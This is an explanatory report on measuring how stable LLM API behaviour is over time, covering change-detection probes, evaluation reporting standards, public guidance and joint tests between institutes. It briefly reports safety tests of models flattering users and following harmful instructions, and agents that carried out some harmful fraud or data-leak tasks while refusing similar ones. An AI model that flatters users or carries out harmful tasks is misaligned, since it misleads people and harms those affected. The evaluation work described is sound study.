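An outside tester could easily have missed the routing error. If misrouting turned half of the affected answers from right to wrong, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower accuracy by 0.4 points, well within the standard error of 1.3 points for a 1,000-question test with 80 per cent accuracy. Misrouting 16 per cent would lower it by 8 points, but only a test during the worst hour would show the full effect. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems.

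### Cheap probes for small changes

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's faults as a reason to monitor services from outside. It also mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran with altered system prompts. The paper's method, B3IT, checks for changes using border inputs, prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely.

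At very low temperatures, border inputs are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and an update then makes the first 1 per cent more probable than the second. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share rises from 50 to 50.2 per cent. At 0.001, the software raises the ratio of 1.01 to the power 1,000, which gives odds of about 21,000 to 1, so the first token appears almost every time. For an ordinary prompt with one clear favourite, the same update would not visibly change the output.

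B3IT finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce different first tokens. Rounding and variation between runs make exact ties common enough in practice, though they should be rare in theory. The method found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints.

B3IT then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. For each input, it adds up the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares and halves the total. If an input used to give "A" and "B" equally often and now gives only "A", the result is 0.5. An unchanged input can also score 0.5 by chance, because three samples from an even split all match a quarter of the time. All five unchanged inputs would do this in the same check about once in 1,000 checks.

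The researchers tested B3IT on nine small open models that they had altered in known ways. It achieved an ROC AUC of 0.9, which is roughly the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one (guessing would give 0.5). Hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Gao and colleagues' test achieved an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 inexpensive commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year. One change has a documented cause. The provider, Together AI, had redirected the name of an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. The causes of the other seven are unconfirmed, so the false alarm rate on live services remains uncertain. The analysis counted only changes that lasted at least four days,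 so it would have ignored a fault that lasted an hour.

B3IT's main limitation is that border inputs are specific to an endpoint. They overlap somewhat between providers of the same model (an odds ratio of 2.40, where 1 means no association) but hardly at all between different models (1.07). Each endpoint therefore needs its own search. A search costs less than half a cent, but testers can't use the resulting scores to tell which vendor's model is more stable. B3IT also needs a low temperature, which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7 don't let testers set.

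A B3IT alarm is best used to trigger a full stability test, because it doesn't show whether a change matters to users. Each B3IT check takes 15 short requests, compared with 800 for a Stability Monitor fingerprint.

### Keeping a time series comparable

Before starting a time series, researchers should decide whether to test a snapshot or an alias. Testing a snapshot shows whether one version keeps behaving the same way, while testing an alias shows what customers who use that name receive. Researchers should also log any version name the service returns, because a provider may redirect an old name, as Together AI did.

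Each round needs a logged start and end time and several repeats of every item. Spreading requests over the day and opening new sessions reduce the risk that one busy hour or a faulty server determines the result. The repeats give a baseline like the one in the GPT-3.5 survey, so the tester can distinguish a change over time from ordinary variation between runs.

The test items, prompts and settings should stay the same. The grader should too, unless the tester regrades the stored answers. A vendor may train a later model on public test items, so a series that follows an alias also needs some private items.

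Testers can detect shifts in the test itself by running anchor models, which they expect to stay the same, alongside the others in every round. If a model's stability score falls from 88 to 84 while the anchors' average falls from 90 to 87, about 3 of the 4 points probably come from the test and 1 from the model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu showed that a similar correction works for human votes. For 18 frequently judged models, subtracting the monthly changes found on pairs of other models reduced the average increase in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

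Anchors can also drift, as the length check showed, so a series needs several. At least one should be an open model that the tester runs with fixed weights, software, chat template and hardware. It can reveal changes in the grader or the evaluation harness, but detecting a fault at a commercial provider requires another anchor on that provider's service.

Closed models used as anchors eventually become unavailable. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months. Of the eight dated snapshots that Chatbot Arena offered in 2023, only two remained there in August 2024, although Arena may have dropped some before their vendors retired them.

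The tester should therefore choose a replacement early and run both anchors together for several rounds. If the old anchor averages 80 and the new one 86 during this overlap, subtracting 6 from the new anchor's later scores continues the series. The estimated gap has its own error, which accumulates with each replacement. If each gap has an independent standard error of 1 point, four replacements add a standard error of 2 points (√4) to any comparison between the start and end of the series. A tester who stores an open model and uses it as the anchor avoids this problem for as long as suitable hardware and software remain available.

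## What published evaluation reports record

To repeat another team's stability test, a tester needs its prompts, settings, provider, dates, grader and number of runs. Two related projects from June 2026 collected published results and checked how much of this information came with them. Most of the results are capability scores, but repeating a stability test requires the same details and more.

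### How often settings are missing

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, then checked whether the records gave the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, it also checked for the harness, the agent's plan and the limits on each run.

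At least one of these items was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations. The maximum length was missing for 95.6 per cent and the temperature for 93.9 per cent. No record for an agent benchmark gave the plan or the limits. The remaining 1,763 combinations may not be repeatable either, because the check doesn't cover seeds, hardware or the number of runs.

However, a field may be blank even though the original report stated the setting. Much of the data comes from programs that copy leaderboards and leave the temperature blank even if a linked paper states it. Some models also have no temperature setting to report. Ghosh and colleagues count 202 of 213 results for GPT-5 as incomplete, although users report that GPT-5 models accept only the default temperature. A record should therefore distinguish "not reported" from "not adjustable".

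The researchers could compare developers' own reports with independent ones for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' reports gave none of the basic settings, while the independent reports gave 16.6 per cent of them on average. Part of this gap may exist because independent testers often use software that logs settings automatically, whereas developers tend to publish tables in announcements.

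The finding on benchmark documentation is weaker. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 desired fields, or 10.7 per cent. But a separate tool that writes descriptions of benchmarks supplies most of the 28 fields, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description were 93 per cent complete and the others 11 per cent. The median therefore mainly reflects how many benchmarks the tool has covered.

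### How far reporters disagree

Readers can rarely check one organisation's score against another's, because 98.2 per cent of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one organisation. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and Ghosh and colleagues flagged 94 of these (51.9 per cent) as divergent because the scores differed by more than 5 per cent of the metric's range. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent across three organisations.

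The reported rate is much lower, at 7.2 per cent, across all of the roughly 900 pairs with results from several parties, probably because most of those pairs have no metric in common.

Even the 51.9 per cent doesn't show how often a repeated test would fail. The software that matches different names for the same benchmark was correct for only 77.4 per cent of a sample, so some comparisons may mix two tests. In another example, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9 per cent in one report and 61.8 per cent in another, but the scores may be for different model sizes, because Meta released several and the example doesn't give the size. The 5 per cent threshold also doesn't account for sampling error. On a 30-question test, a difference of two correct answers exceeds it.

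### Standardising through shared software

Earlier attempts to make scores comparable gave testers the same software. Three evaluation harnesses became especially common:

| Harness | Developer | What it makes uniform |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Stanford University | Test items, prompt format, decoding settings and metrics, in one recipe per test |
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | Dataset, number of worked examples in the prompt, generation settings and scoring rule for each task |
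| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | A detailed log of the prompts, tools, limits and individual answers, including for agents |

Teams that use the same version of one harness can start from the same test setup, but teams that use different harnesses may run different tests under the same name. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with HELM and 48.8 with lm-evaluation-harness.

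Sharing a harness also doesn't keep the software around it the same. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open models with about 7 billion parameters each, then compared the scores with HELM's published ones, question by question. In one benchmark, the model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. Both runs used the same recipe, data and seed, and all 1,000 question IDs matched, but the runs had no questions in common. A newer version of a data-processing library had ordered the rows differently, so the same random selection picked different products.

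Another mismatch came from how the model was served. On a reasoning benchmark, the published answers from Pythia-6.9B were all empty and scored zero, because the recipe stopped generation at the first line break and the provider's copy of the model began every answer with one. In the local rerun, the answers were not empty and earned some points. HELM had standardised the decoding settings, including a temperature of 0, but the recipe did not specify the provider.

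On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 per cent of the scores matched for each of the three models. The recipe sets the temperature to 1, so some differences are normal. Raw agreement also depends on the success rate. A model with a 4 per cent chance of getting each question right would also reach about 92 per cent, mostly because it would get the same questions wrong both times.

### One format for results from different tools

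*Every Eval Ever* lets testers use any harness but standardises how results are recorded. By May 4, 2026, its public database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, originally in 31 formats. *Evaluation Cards* takes its data on individual runs from this project and shares several authors with it, so their findings are not independent.

Each record is a structured text file that describes one evaluation of one model. It lists the tester, harness, model, access route, settings, metric and score. An optional companion file holds every prompt, answer and individual score. Few fields are required, so the database can include incomplete old results, and unknown settings stay blank rather than being given a default value.

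Converters translate logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into this format. For example, lm-evaluation-harness stores a score and its standard error under two separate labels. The converter combines them into one result and records whether a high score is good or bad. Other converters read public leaderboards.

A converter can also introduce errors. If an answer in an lm-evaluation-harness log has no numerical score, the converter enters 0 and marks it wrong. A question left unscored in all ten runs would then appear to have a perfectly stable wrong answer. A tester should therefore check for missing scores before calculating agreement.

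Most reports in the database disclose little about settings. Averaged equally across the 31 formats, 23 per cent of records include the temperature and 27 per cent include the provider. When each result counts equally, the provider is missing or unknown in 98 per cent. About 71 per cent of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers rarely present such details in a form that software can read. These omissions matter for stability because the same model weights can behave very differently at two providers, as the tests of Kimi K2 showed.

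### A record for a repeat-run test

The invented team in Leeds asked Claude Opus 4.7 the same 200 questions ten times. Its result would fit into the format as follows:

| Information | Place in the record | The Leeds team's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Source metadata | The team, which ran the test itself |
| Software | Evaluation library | Name and version of its script |
| Model and provider | Model information | Claude Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's own service |
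| Settings | Generation configuration | Temperature blank, with a note that the model rejects it |
| Score | Evaluation results | 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the name of the statistic |
| Answers | Companion file | 2,000 rows with prompt, answer and score |
| Number of runs | No main field | 10, in a field for additional details |
| Rewording set | No main field | "None", in the same field |
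| Run dates | One optional time for the test | The start time only |

The last three rows show where the format falls short for measuring stability. The team could submit its ten runs as ten records. The checking software would accept them but warn that they look like duplicates, because the model, test, metric and tester are the same. An analyst who later removed duplicates would delete the repeats that the test was meant to collect. If the team submits one record, each of the 2,000 rows needs a run number. The Inspect converter keeps the number that Inspect gives to each repeat, but teams that don't use it would have to put the number in a free-form field.

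The format gives each question a fingerprint, which the software calculates from the prompt and the correct answer. This is useful for matching repeats of a question, and comparing fingerprints showed that the two HELM runs about products had used different questions. In a rewording test, however, ten wordings of one question would produce ten fingerprints, so an analyst who matched answers by fingerprint would treat them as ten questions. For such a test, the record also needs an identifier for the original question and a label for each wording.

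The only required date is the record's creation date. The test date is optional, and if a HELM log lacks it, the converter uses the retrieval time. A March test converted in September could therefore appear to be from September, which would spoil a study of stability over time. A single date also can't show whether the team sent its ten runs in one burst or spread them over a day. Recording a run number, a wording label and a time for each request would fill these gaps.

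### A summary card for each model

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, first published in November 2025) is a separate proposal from the similarly named *Evaluation Cards*, although its lead author contributed to both. It reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short summary for developers to publish with each model, listing the languages, benchmarks, metrics, prompting methods and safety tests. *Evaluation Cards* instead combines results from many reporters and fills in most of its fields automatically.

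Dhar and colleagues tried to complete cards for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found the metric for all nine capability benchmarks, but often had to search other papers and websites for it. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 capability scores but no metric or prompting method for any of them.

These cards are more informative than an automatic count of blank fields because people searched several documents for each answer, but three models are too few to estimate a general rate. The card's only place for the temperature, provider, dates or number of runs is a footnote, so even a complete card wouldn't let a reader repeat a stability test.

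### Whether disclosure makes results comparable

Critics of disclosure can point out that LLaMA 65B's scores of 63.7 and 48.8 remain incomparable even after a reader learns which harness produced each, because fully describing two different tests doesn't make them the same test. Supporters reply that disclosure lets readers adjust for the difference or reject the comparison. How far readers can adjust depends on whether the difference arose before or after the model answered.

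Readers can often correct for differences that arise afterwards. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B from one program and 8.79 from another. The first program divided the total error by the number of tokens, and the second divided the same total by the number of words. A reader who knows both counts can convert one figure into the other. In a text with 1.3 tokens per word, a perplexity of 5 per token equals 5^1.3, or about 8.1, per word.

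The same applies to the grader and the statistic in a stability test. If the teams in Leeds and Lyon both published their raw answers, a reader could grade them by one rule and calculate the same statistic. But the teams also used different providers, which had already affected the answers. The reader can't calculate what Claude would have written through the other provider, so they can only reject the comparison or run the test again.

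Rejecting incomplete reports prevents a buyer from choosing a model because of a difference between two tests, but it leaves little to compare when most reports are incomplete. A reader who insisted on both the temperature and the maximum answer length would have to reject at least 96 per cent of the combinations that Ghosh and colleagues examined. Disclosure therefore works best when evaluators also follow a few common rules for the steps before the model answers and share the raw answers so that others can redo the later steps.

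### Leaks, secrecy and effort

Publishing raw answers usually means publishing the questions too. Vendors may then train later models on them, deliberately or not, and a model that has memorised an answer will look stable on that question even if it is unstable on others. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing fingerprints of private questions alongside coded answers such as "A, A, B". Readers could recalculate agreement from the coded answers, and another team with the same questions could check them against the fingerprints. Outsiders would still have to trust that the questions were suitable.

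Commercial secrecy also limits disclosure. Batzner and colleagues expect that some laboratories will keep omitting the settings of proprietary systems. A vendor that keeps its system prompt secret could still publish its model's answers from repeated runs, which would let readers check the calculation but not repeat the test.

The third drawback is the effort required. According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier forms of documentation were not widely adopted, and filling in new ones by hand duplicates work. Dhar and colleagues still want developers to write the card, but suggest templates and software that drafts the entries. Converters reduce the work further when the original tool has kept a good log.

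Missing records also cost money if someone has to rerun the test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing about 230,000 results would cost between $4,000 and $368,000, depending on model prices and whether a model grades the answers. Their middle estimate is 96 cents per result. These figures leave out agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, all of which would raise the cost of a stability test. No one can reproduce the original run on a hosted model that the vendor has since changed or withdrawn, so the tester has to log the provider, settings and dates during the test.

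## Guidance from public bodies and joint tests between organisations

Testers who want comparable scores have to agree on prompts, settings and graders before they start. Public bodies began publishing common guidance on this in 2026, though most of it concerns capability tests. Some organisations have also tested the same models together, and their reports show which parts of a shared plan are hard to keep consistent.

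### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

On January 30, 2026, NIST published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software sends the questions and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) divides the work into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

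NIST gives four design principles for the second stage. Princeton University's comment on the draft lists them as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. A comparable protocol allows meaningful comparison between models, and an externally valid one resembles real use. Performance optimisation means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities, so it can conflict with comparability when different models need different prompts.

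NIST treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. This works for measuring an average score but not for measuring repeat-run stability. Suppose a model averages 70 per cent, half the variance in its results comes from reruns of the same question, and the budget covers 500 answers. Asking 500 questions once gives a standard error of 2.0 points for accuracy on similar questions, while asking 100 questions five times gives 3.5 points. A tester who weighs only cost against uncertainty in the average would therefore ask each question once, which can't show whether the model repeats its answers.

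The draft also covers sensitivity analyses, in which a tester varies a setting and checks how much the result changes. NIST warns that the statistical analysis may leave out prompt format and task conditions, even though both can affect results. According to its introduction, the draft focuses on model capabilities, but many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness.

### Princeton's request for repeated runs

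In March 2026, researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability a fifth design principle in its new guidance. They argued that the guidance should explain how to measure reliability, because NIST's 2023 risk framework already treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI.

The researchers want repeated runs to be a "fundamental protocol requirement". In less binding terms, they recommend testing with reworded prompts, altered data formats and simulated tool faults. They also want reports to show how much results vary between runs of each task and how rewording affects them, with a warning that a single run doesn't show that a capability is reliable.

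The main objection to requiring repeated runs is their cost. That objection is much weaker when a report claims that a model behaves consistently, because a single run per task can't support that claim.

NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received. That summer, an international group that includes the United States published guidance that partly meets Princeton's request.

### The Network's best-practice document

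*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The Network completed it in July 2026 for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations developed. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2 and links to the January draft of that document, which suggests that NIST had not published a final version by July.

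The Network treats the comparability of scoring separately from that of prompts and settings. Evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria and graders, but how strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. For example, an evaluator should send two models the same prompt to compare how steadily they answer the same customer, but may need a different prompt for each model to find out the most it can do.

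A shared grader can still be biased, so the Network also asks evaluators to check model graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

The Network recommends repeated runs more firmly than NIST's draft does. It advises running several trials per question to reduce uncertainty and measure how much the answers vary, with the number of trials depending on the budget. It also warns that answers can vary at temperature 0 and that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

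However, the Network's proposed check for a faulty provider is weak. It suggests that evaluators try an exploratory set of only two to five questions and compare the results with published scores. With five questions, an endpoint whose true accuracy has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent would still get at least four right about a third of the time, and one still at 80 per cent would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

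The document gives uneven support for the four kinds of stability:

| Kind | What the Network provides | What testers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run | Advice to run several trials per question | The number of trials and the measure of agreement |
| Rewording | Advice to record each change to a prompt | Which rewordings to use and how to score the spread |
| Conversational | A definition of multi-turn tests | The earlier turns, personas and pushback |
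| Over time | Advice to log the model version, provider and settings | The test dates and the anchor models |

These gaps partly follow from the document's scope. The Network excludes propensity evaluations, and with them many questions about stability, such as whether a model refuses the same requests or recommends the same brands each time. It also excludes tests of agents, although it notes that many of the document's practices apply to them and refers readers to other sources, including Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network will give agents particular attention in its next round of guidance.

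### Uniform prompts or the best prompt for each model

The Network's members had already agreed in February 2026 that the purpose of a test should decide how much effort testers put into prompts. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives two possible aims, measuring a model's best performance and measuring its performance in expected real-world use. The agreement leaves open what testers with different aims should do if they want to compare results.

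One reason to use the same prompts for every model is to limit the tester's influence on the scores. If a team spends a week improving the prompt for model X and an hour on the prompt for model Y, the gap between the scores partly reflects this difference in effort. Fixed prompts also make a test easier for other teams to repeat.

Uniform prompts also make better use of a small test set. The Network wants evaluators to tune prompts on one group of questions and report results on another, because a prompt chosen for its score on some questions will look too good on them. It suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. With 200 questions, that might leave 50 for the final test. At 80 per cent accuracy, the standard error would then be 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if a fixed prompt allowed the tester to use all 200. The Network calls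 these shares a rule of thumb and says a very large set needs a smaller share for tuning.

The case for elicitation is that a uniform prompt may suit one model better than another. In an invented example, a prompt asks for a single letter and forbids explanation. Model X gives the same answer in 92 per cent of pairs of runs, and model Y does so in 75 per cent. When Y may write out its reasoning first, its agreement rises to 90 per cent. The first comparison is useful to a company that needs one-letter answers, but it would mislead one that would let Y write out its reasoning.

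Elicitation carries an extra risk when the score measures stability. A tester could add "if unsure, choose B" to the prompt, which would make the answers agree more often without making them more useful. The tester should therefore tune the prompt for answer quality, then measure stability on questions not used in the tuning.

The two approaches measure different things, so a report can include both, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses. The uniform version seems the better starting point for comparing vendors on behavioural stability, because the aim is usually to learn how models behave in ordinary use. The elicited version then shows how much a customer could gain by adapting the prompt.

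### Joint tests by government institutes

In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same sample by the same procedure, and the spread of their results shows how much the measurement depends on the laboratory. The nearest equivalents for AI models are the Network's joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the three published exercises and found none after July 2025. The three were a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and a test of agents in July 2025.

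Participants often shared the work instead of each repeating the whole test. The lead institutes ran the models in all three exercises, and no model runs by Kenya or Canada are documented. Adan and colleagues are mainly concerned with who has authority over an evaluation, but the division of work also limits what the exercises can show about measurement. If an institute only annotates answers, the exercise can't show how that institute's software or provider would have changed them.

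The multilingual part of the second exercise tested whether safeguards work across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij et al., 2026) reports that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on five kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and violent crime. Singapore ran the tests for ten languages on its own platform and supplied the instructions for the human annotators. The software and scoring rules were therefore the same throughout, but the annotators changed with the language. If answers in one language look less safe, the cause could be the model, the translation or a stricter team of annotators.

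### One testing institute and nine languages

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which had two strands. In the first, Singapore tested two models as agents on tasks that involved fraud or could leak sensitive information. The 156 tasks were available in English and eight other languages. Singapore ran them all with Moonshot, a Singaporean test program unrelated to the company Moonshot AI, and used the same simple scaffold for both agents.

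Drawing on the previous exercise, the institutes used two model graders instead of one and kept the graders' verdicts off the human annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. One grader's verdicts still differed from the annotators' in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, and the other's in 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language.

Annotators also applied the scoring rules differently. Some always chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a task as impossible to assess. The report even gives two figures for the larger agent's baseline pass rate in English, 57.1 per cent from the Canadian institute and 60 per cent from the French institute. The cause is unclear, but treating unscorable answers differently could produce such a gap. Excluding eight such answers from the 156 tasks would raise 57.1 per cent to about 60.

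Each model was run only once in each language. The larger agent passed 15 more tasks in English than in Farsi. If half the variation in outcomes came from differences between reruns, two runs in the same language would typically differ by about 6 tasks. Rerun variation alone would be hard to reconcile with a gap of 15, but it could easily explain smaller differences between languages. Seah and colleagues noticed that agents carried out some harmful tasks but refused similar ones, and suggested that random variation might be the cause. Repeated runs would have tested that explanation.

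South Korea repeated its runs, testing the larger agent five times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and found no significant change in the pass rate. Average safety therefore did not depend much on temperature, but this result does not show whether the agent passed the same tasks each time.

The participants' main advice on method was to agree in advance on how to judge ambiguous tasks. For example, they had to decide whether sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name counts as a leak. They also recommended separate pass rates for each type of scenario. A single pass rate is hard to interpret because refusing is correct when a request is criminal but a failure when it is harmless.

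### Three institutes with a shared baseline

The second strand was closer to an interlaboratory comparison because the UK institute, Australia's institute and the EU AI Office all ran the models. They tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and Intercode, two capability benchmarks made up of hacking puzzles. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same two main tools. Each body then varied different settings and held the rest constant.

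The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on the success rate. In the combined statistical analysis, neither removing one tool nor adding instructions to reason step by step had a significant effect. Higher temperatures clearly reduced model E's success but not model F's. On Intercode, model E's average score fell by about 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15.

The two models differed in randomness at the same temperature because F sampled only from its 64 most probable tokens, with a top-p of 0.95, while E had no such restrictions. Seah and colleagues suggest that these restrictions explain why F reacted less. A protocol that fixes temperature therefore also has to fix, or at least report, the other decoding settings.

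The participants recommended short trials to find good settings for each model before the full test, which favours elicitation over uniform settings. Reporting errors can easily undermine such advice. The report's analysis attributes the loss at high temperatures to model E, but its list of key findings attributes it to model F, so a tester who read only the list would worry about the wrong model.

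Although the benchmarks measure capability, repeated attempts at the same task also show how stable a model's results are. Of the 79 Intercode tasks, model F solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and model E did the same with 39. Each model's outcome was therefore unpredictable on about half the tasks.

Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may be enough to estimate the average success rate, but further attempts still reveal more tasks with inconsistent results. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 41 per cent in five attempts and 65 per cent in ten.

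A fault in a shared test affects every institute that uses it, so their results can agree closely and still be wrong. For example, the instructions for one Intercode task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

Despite the common baseline, the published analysis doesn't estimate how much results vary between institutes. Its statistical model has terms for the tested model, the task and the settings, but not for the institute that ran the test. The institutes also varied different settings, so an institute's effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the setting it changed. A future exercise could have every institute run the whole baseline independently and publish each result.

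Three institutes would still be too few to estimate the standard deviation between laboratories precisely. If laboratory results follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval runs from about half the estimate to about six times it, so an estimate of 4 points would have an interval of about 2 to 25 points.

### Tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models. Each company ran its internal tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed. The tests covered tendencies such as flattering the user and following harmful instructions, so they come closer to measuring behavioural stability than most capability benchmarks do.

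The exercise can't show whether two laboratories would get the same result, because the companies did not run a common protocol. If Anthropic's tests found that a model often flattered users and OpenAI's found that it seldom did, the difference could come from the questions, the graders or the settings. Each company also knew its own models better. OpenAI cautioned that the exercise did not aim for exact comparisons. A stricter design would have both companies run both sets of tests on the same model snapshots. The difference between the two companies' results on the same set would measure the effect of the laboratory.

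### Formal standards and EU law

The glossary of NIST's draft, adapting the international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under varied circumstances. A system can meet this definition even if many of its individual answers change. For example, an agent might solve 70 of 100 tasks with each of two wordings, yet as many as 60 outcomes could differ between them.

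The EU AI Act has a similar limitation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle. This is close to a duty of stability over time, but it concerns the level of performance more than whether each answer stays the same. The article doesn't specify a number of runs or an acceptable spread, and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

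The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Network, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity. This requirement applies to the evaluation, so a vendor could meet it even if its model's answers were unstable.

### NIST's programmes of summer 2026

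NIST also started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary and that the programme will expand in four phases. Any model that works with NIST's interface and meets the evaluation criteria can enter, although the first phase accepts only a limited number. Testing every model on the same unseen data through the same interface removes two sources of difference between results. A stability score would also need repeated or reworded questions. NIST warns against reading too much into early results from a small number of datasets and tasks.

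NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published as a draft in August 2026, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The comment period closed on October 6, 2026. The framework standardises how organisations plan an assessment but lets them choose its contents, so a bank and a hospital could both follow it and still produce stability scores that aren't comparable.
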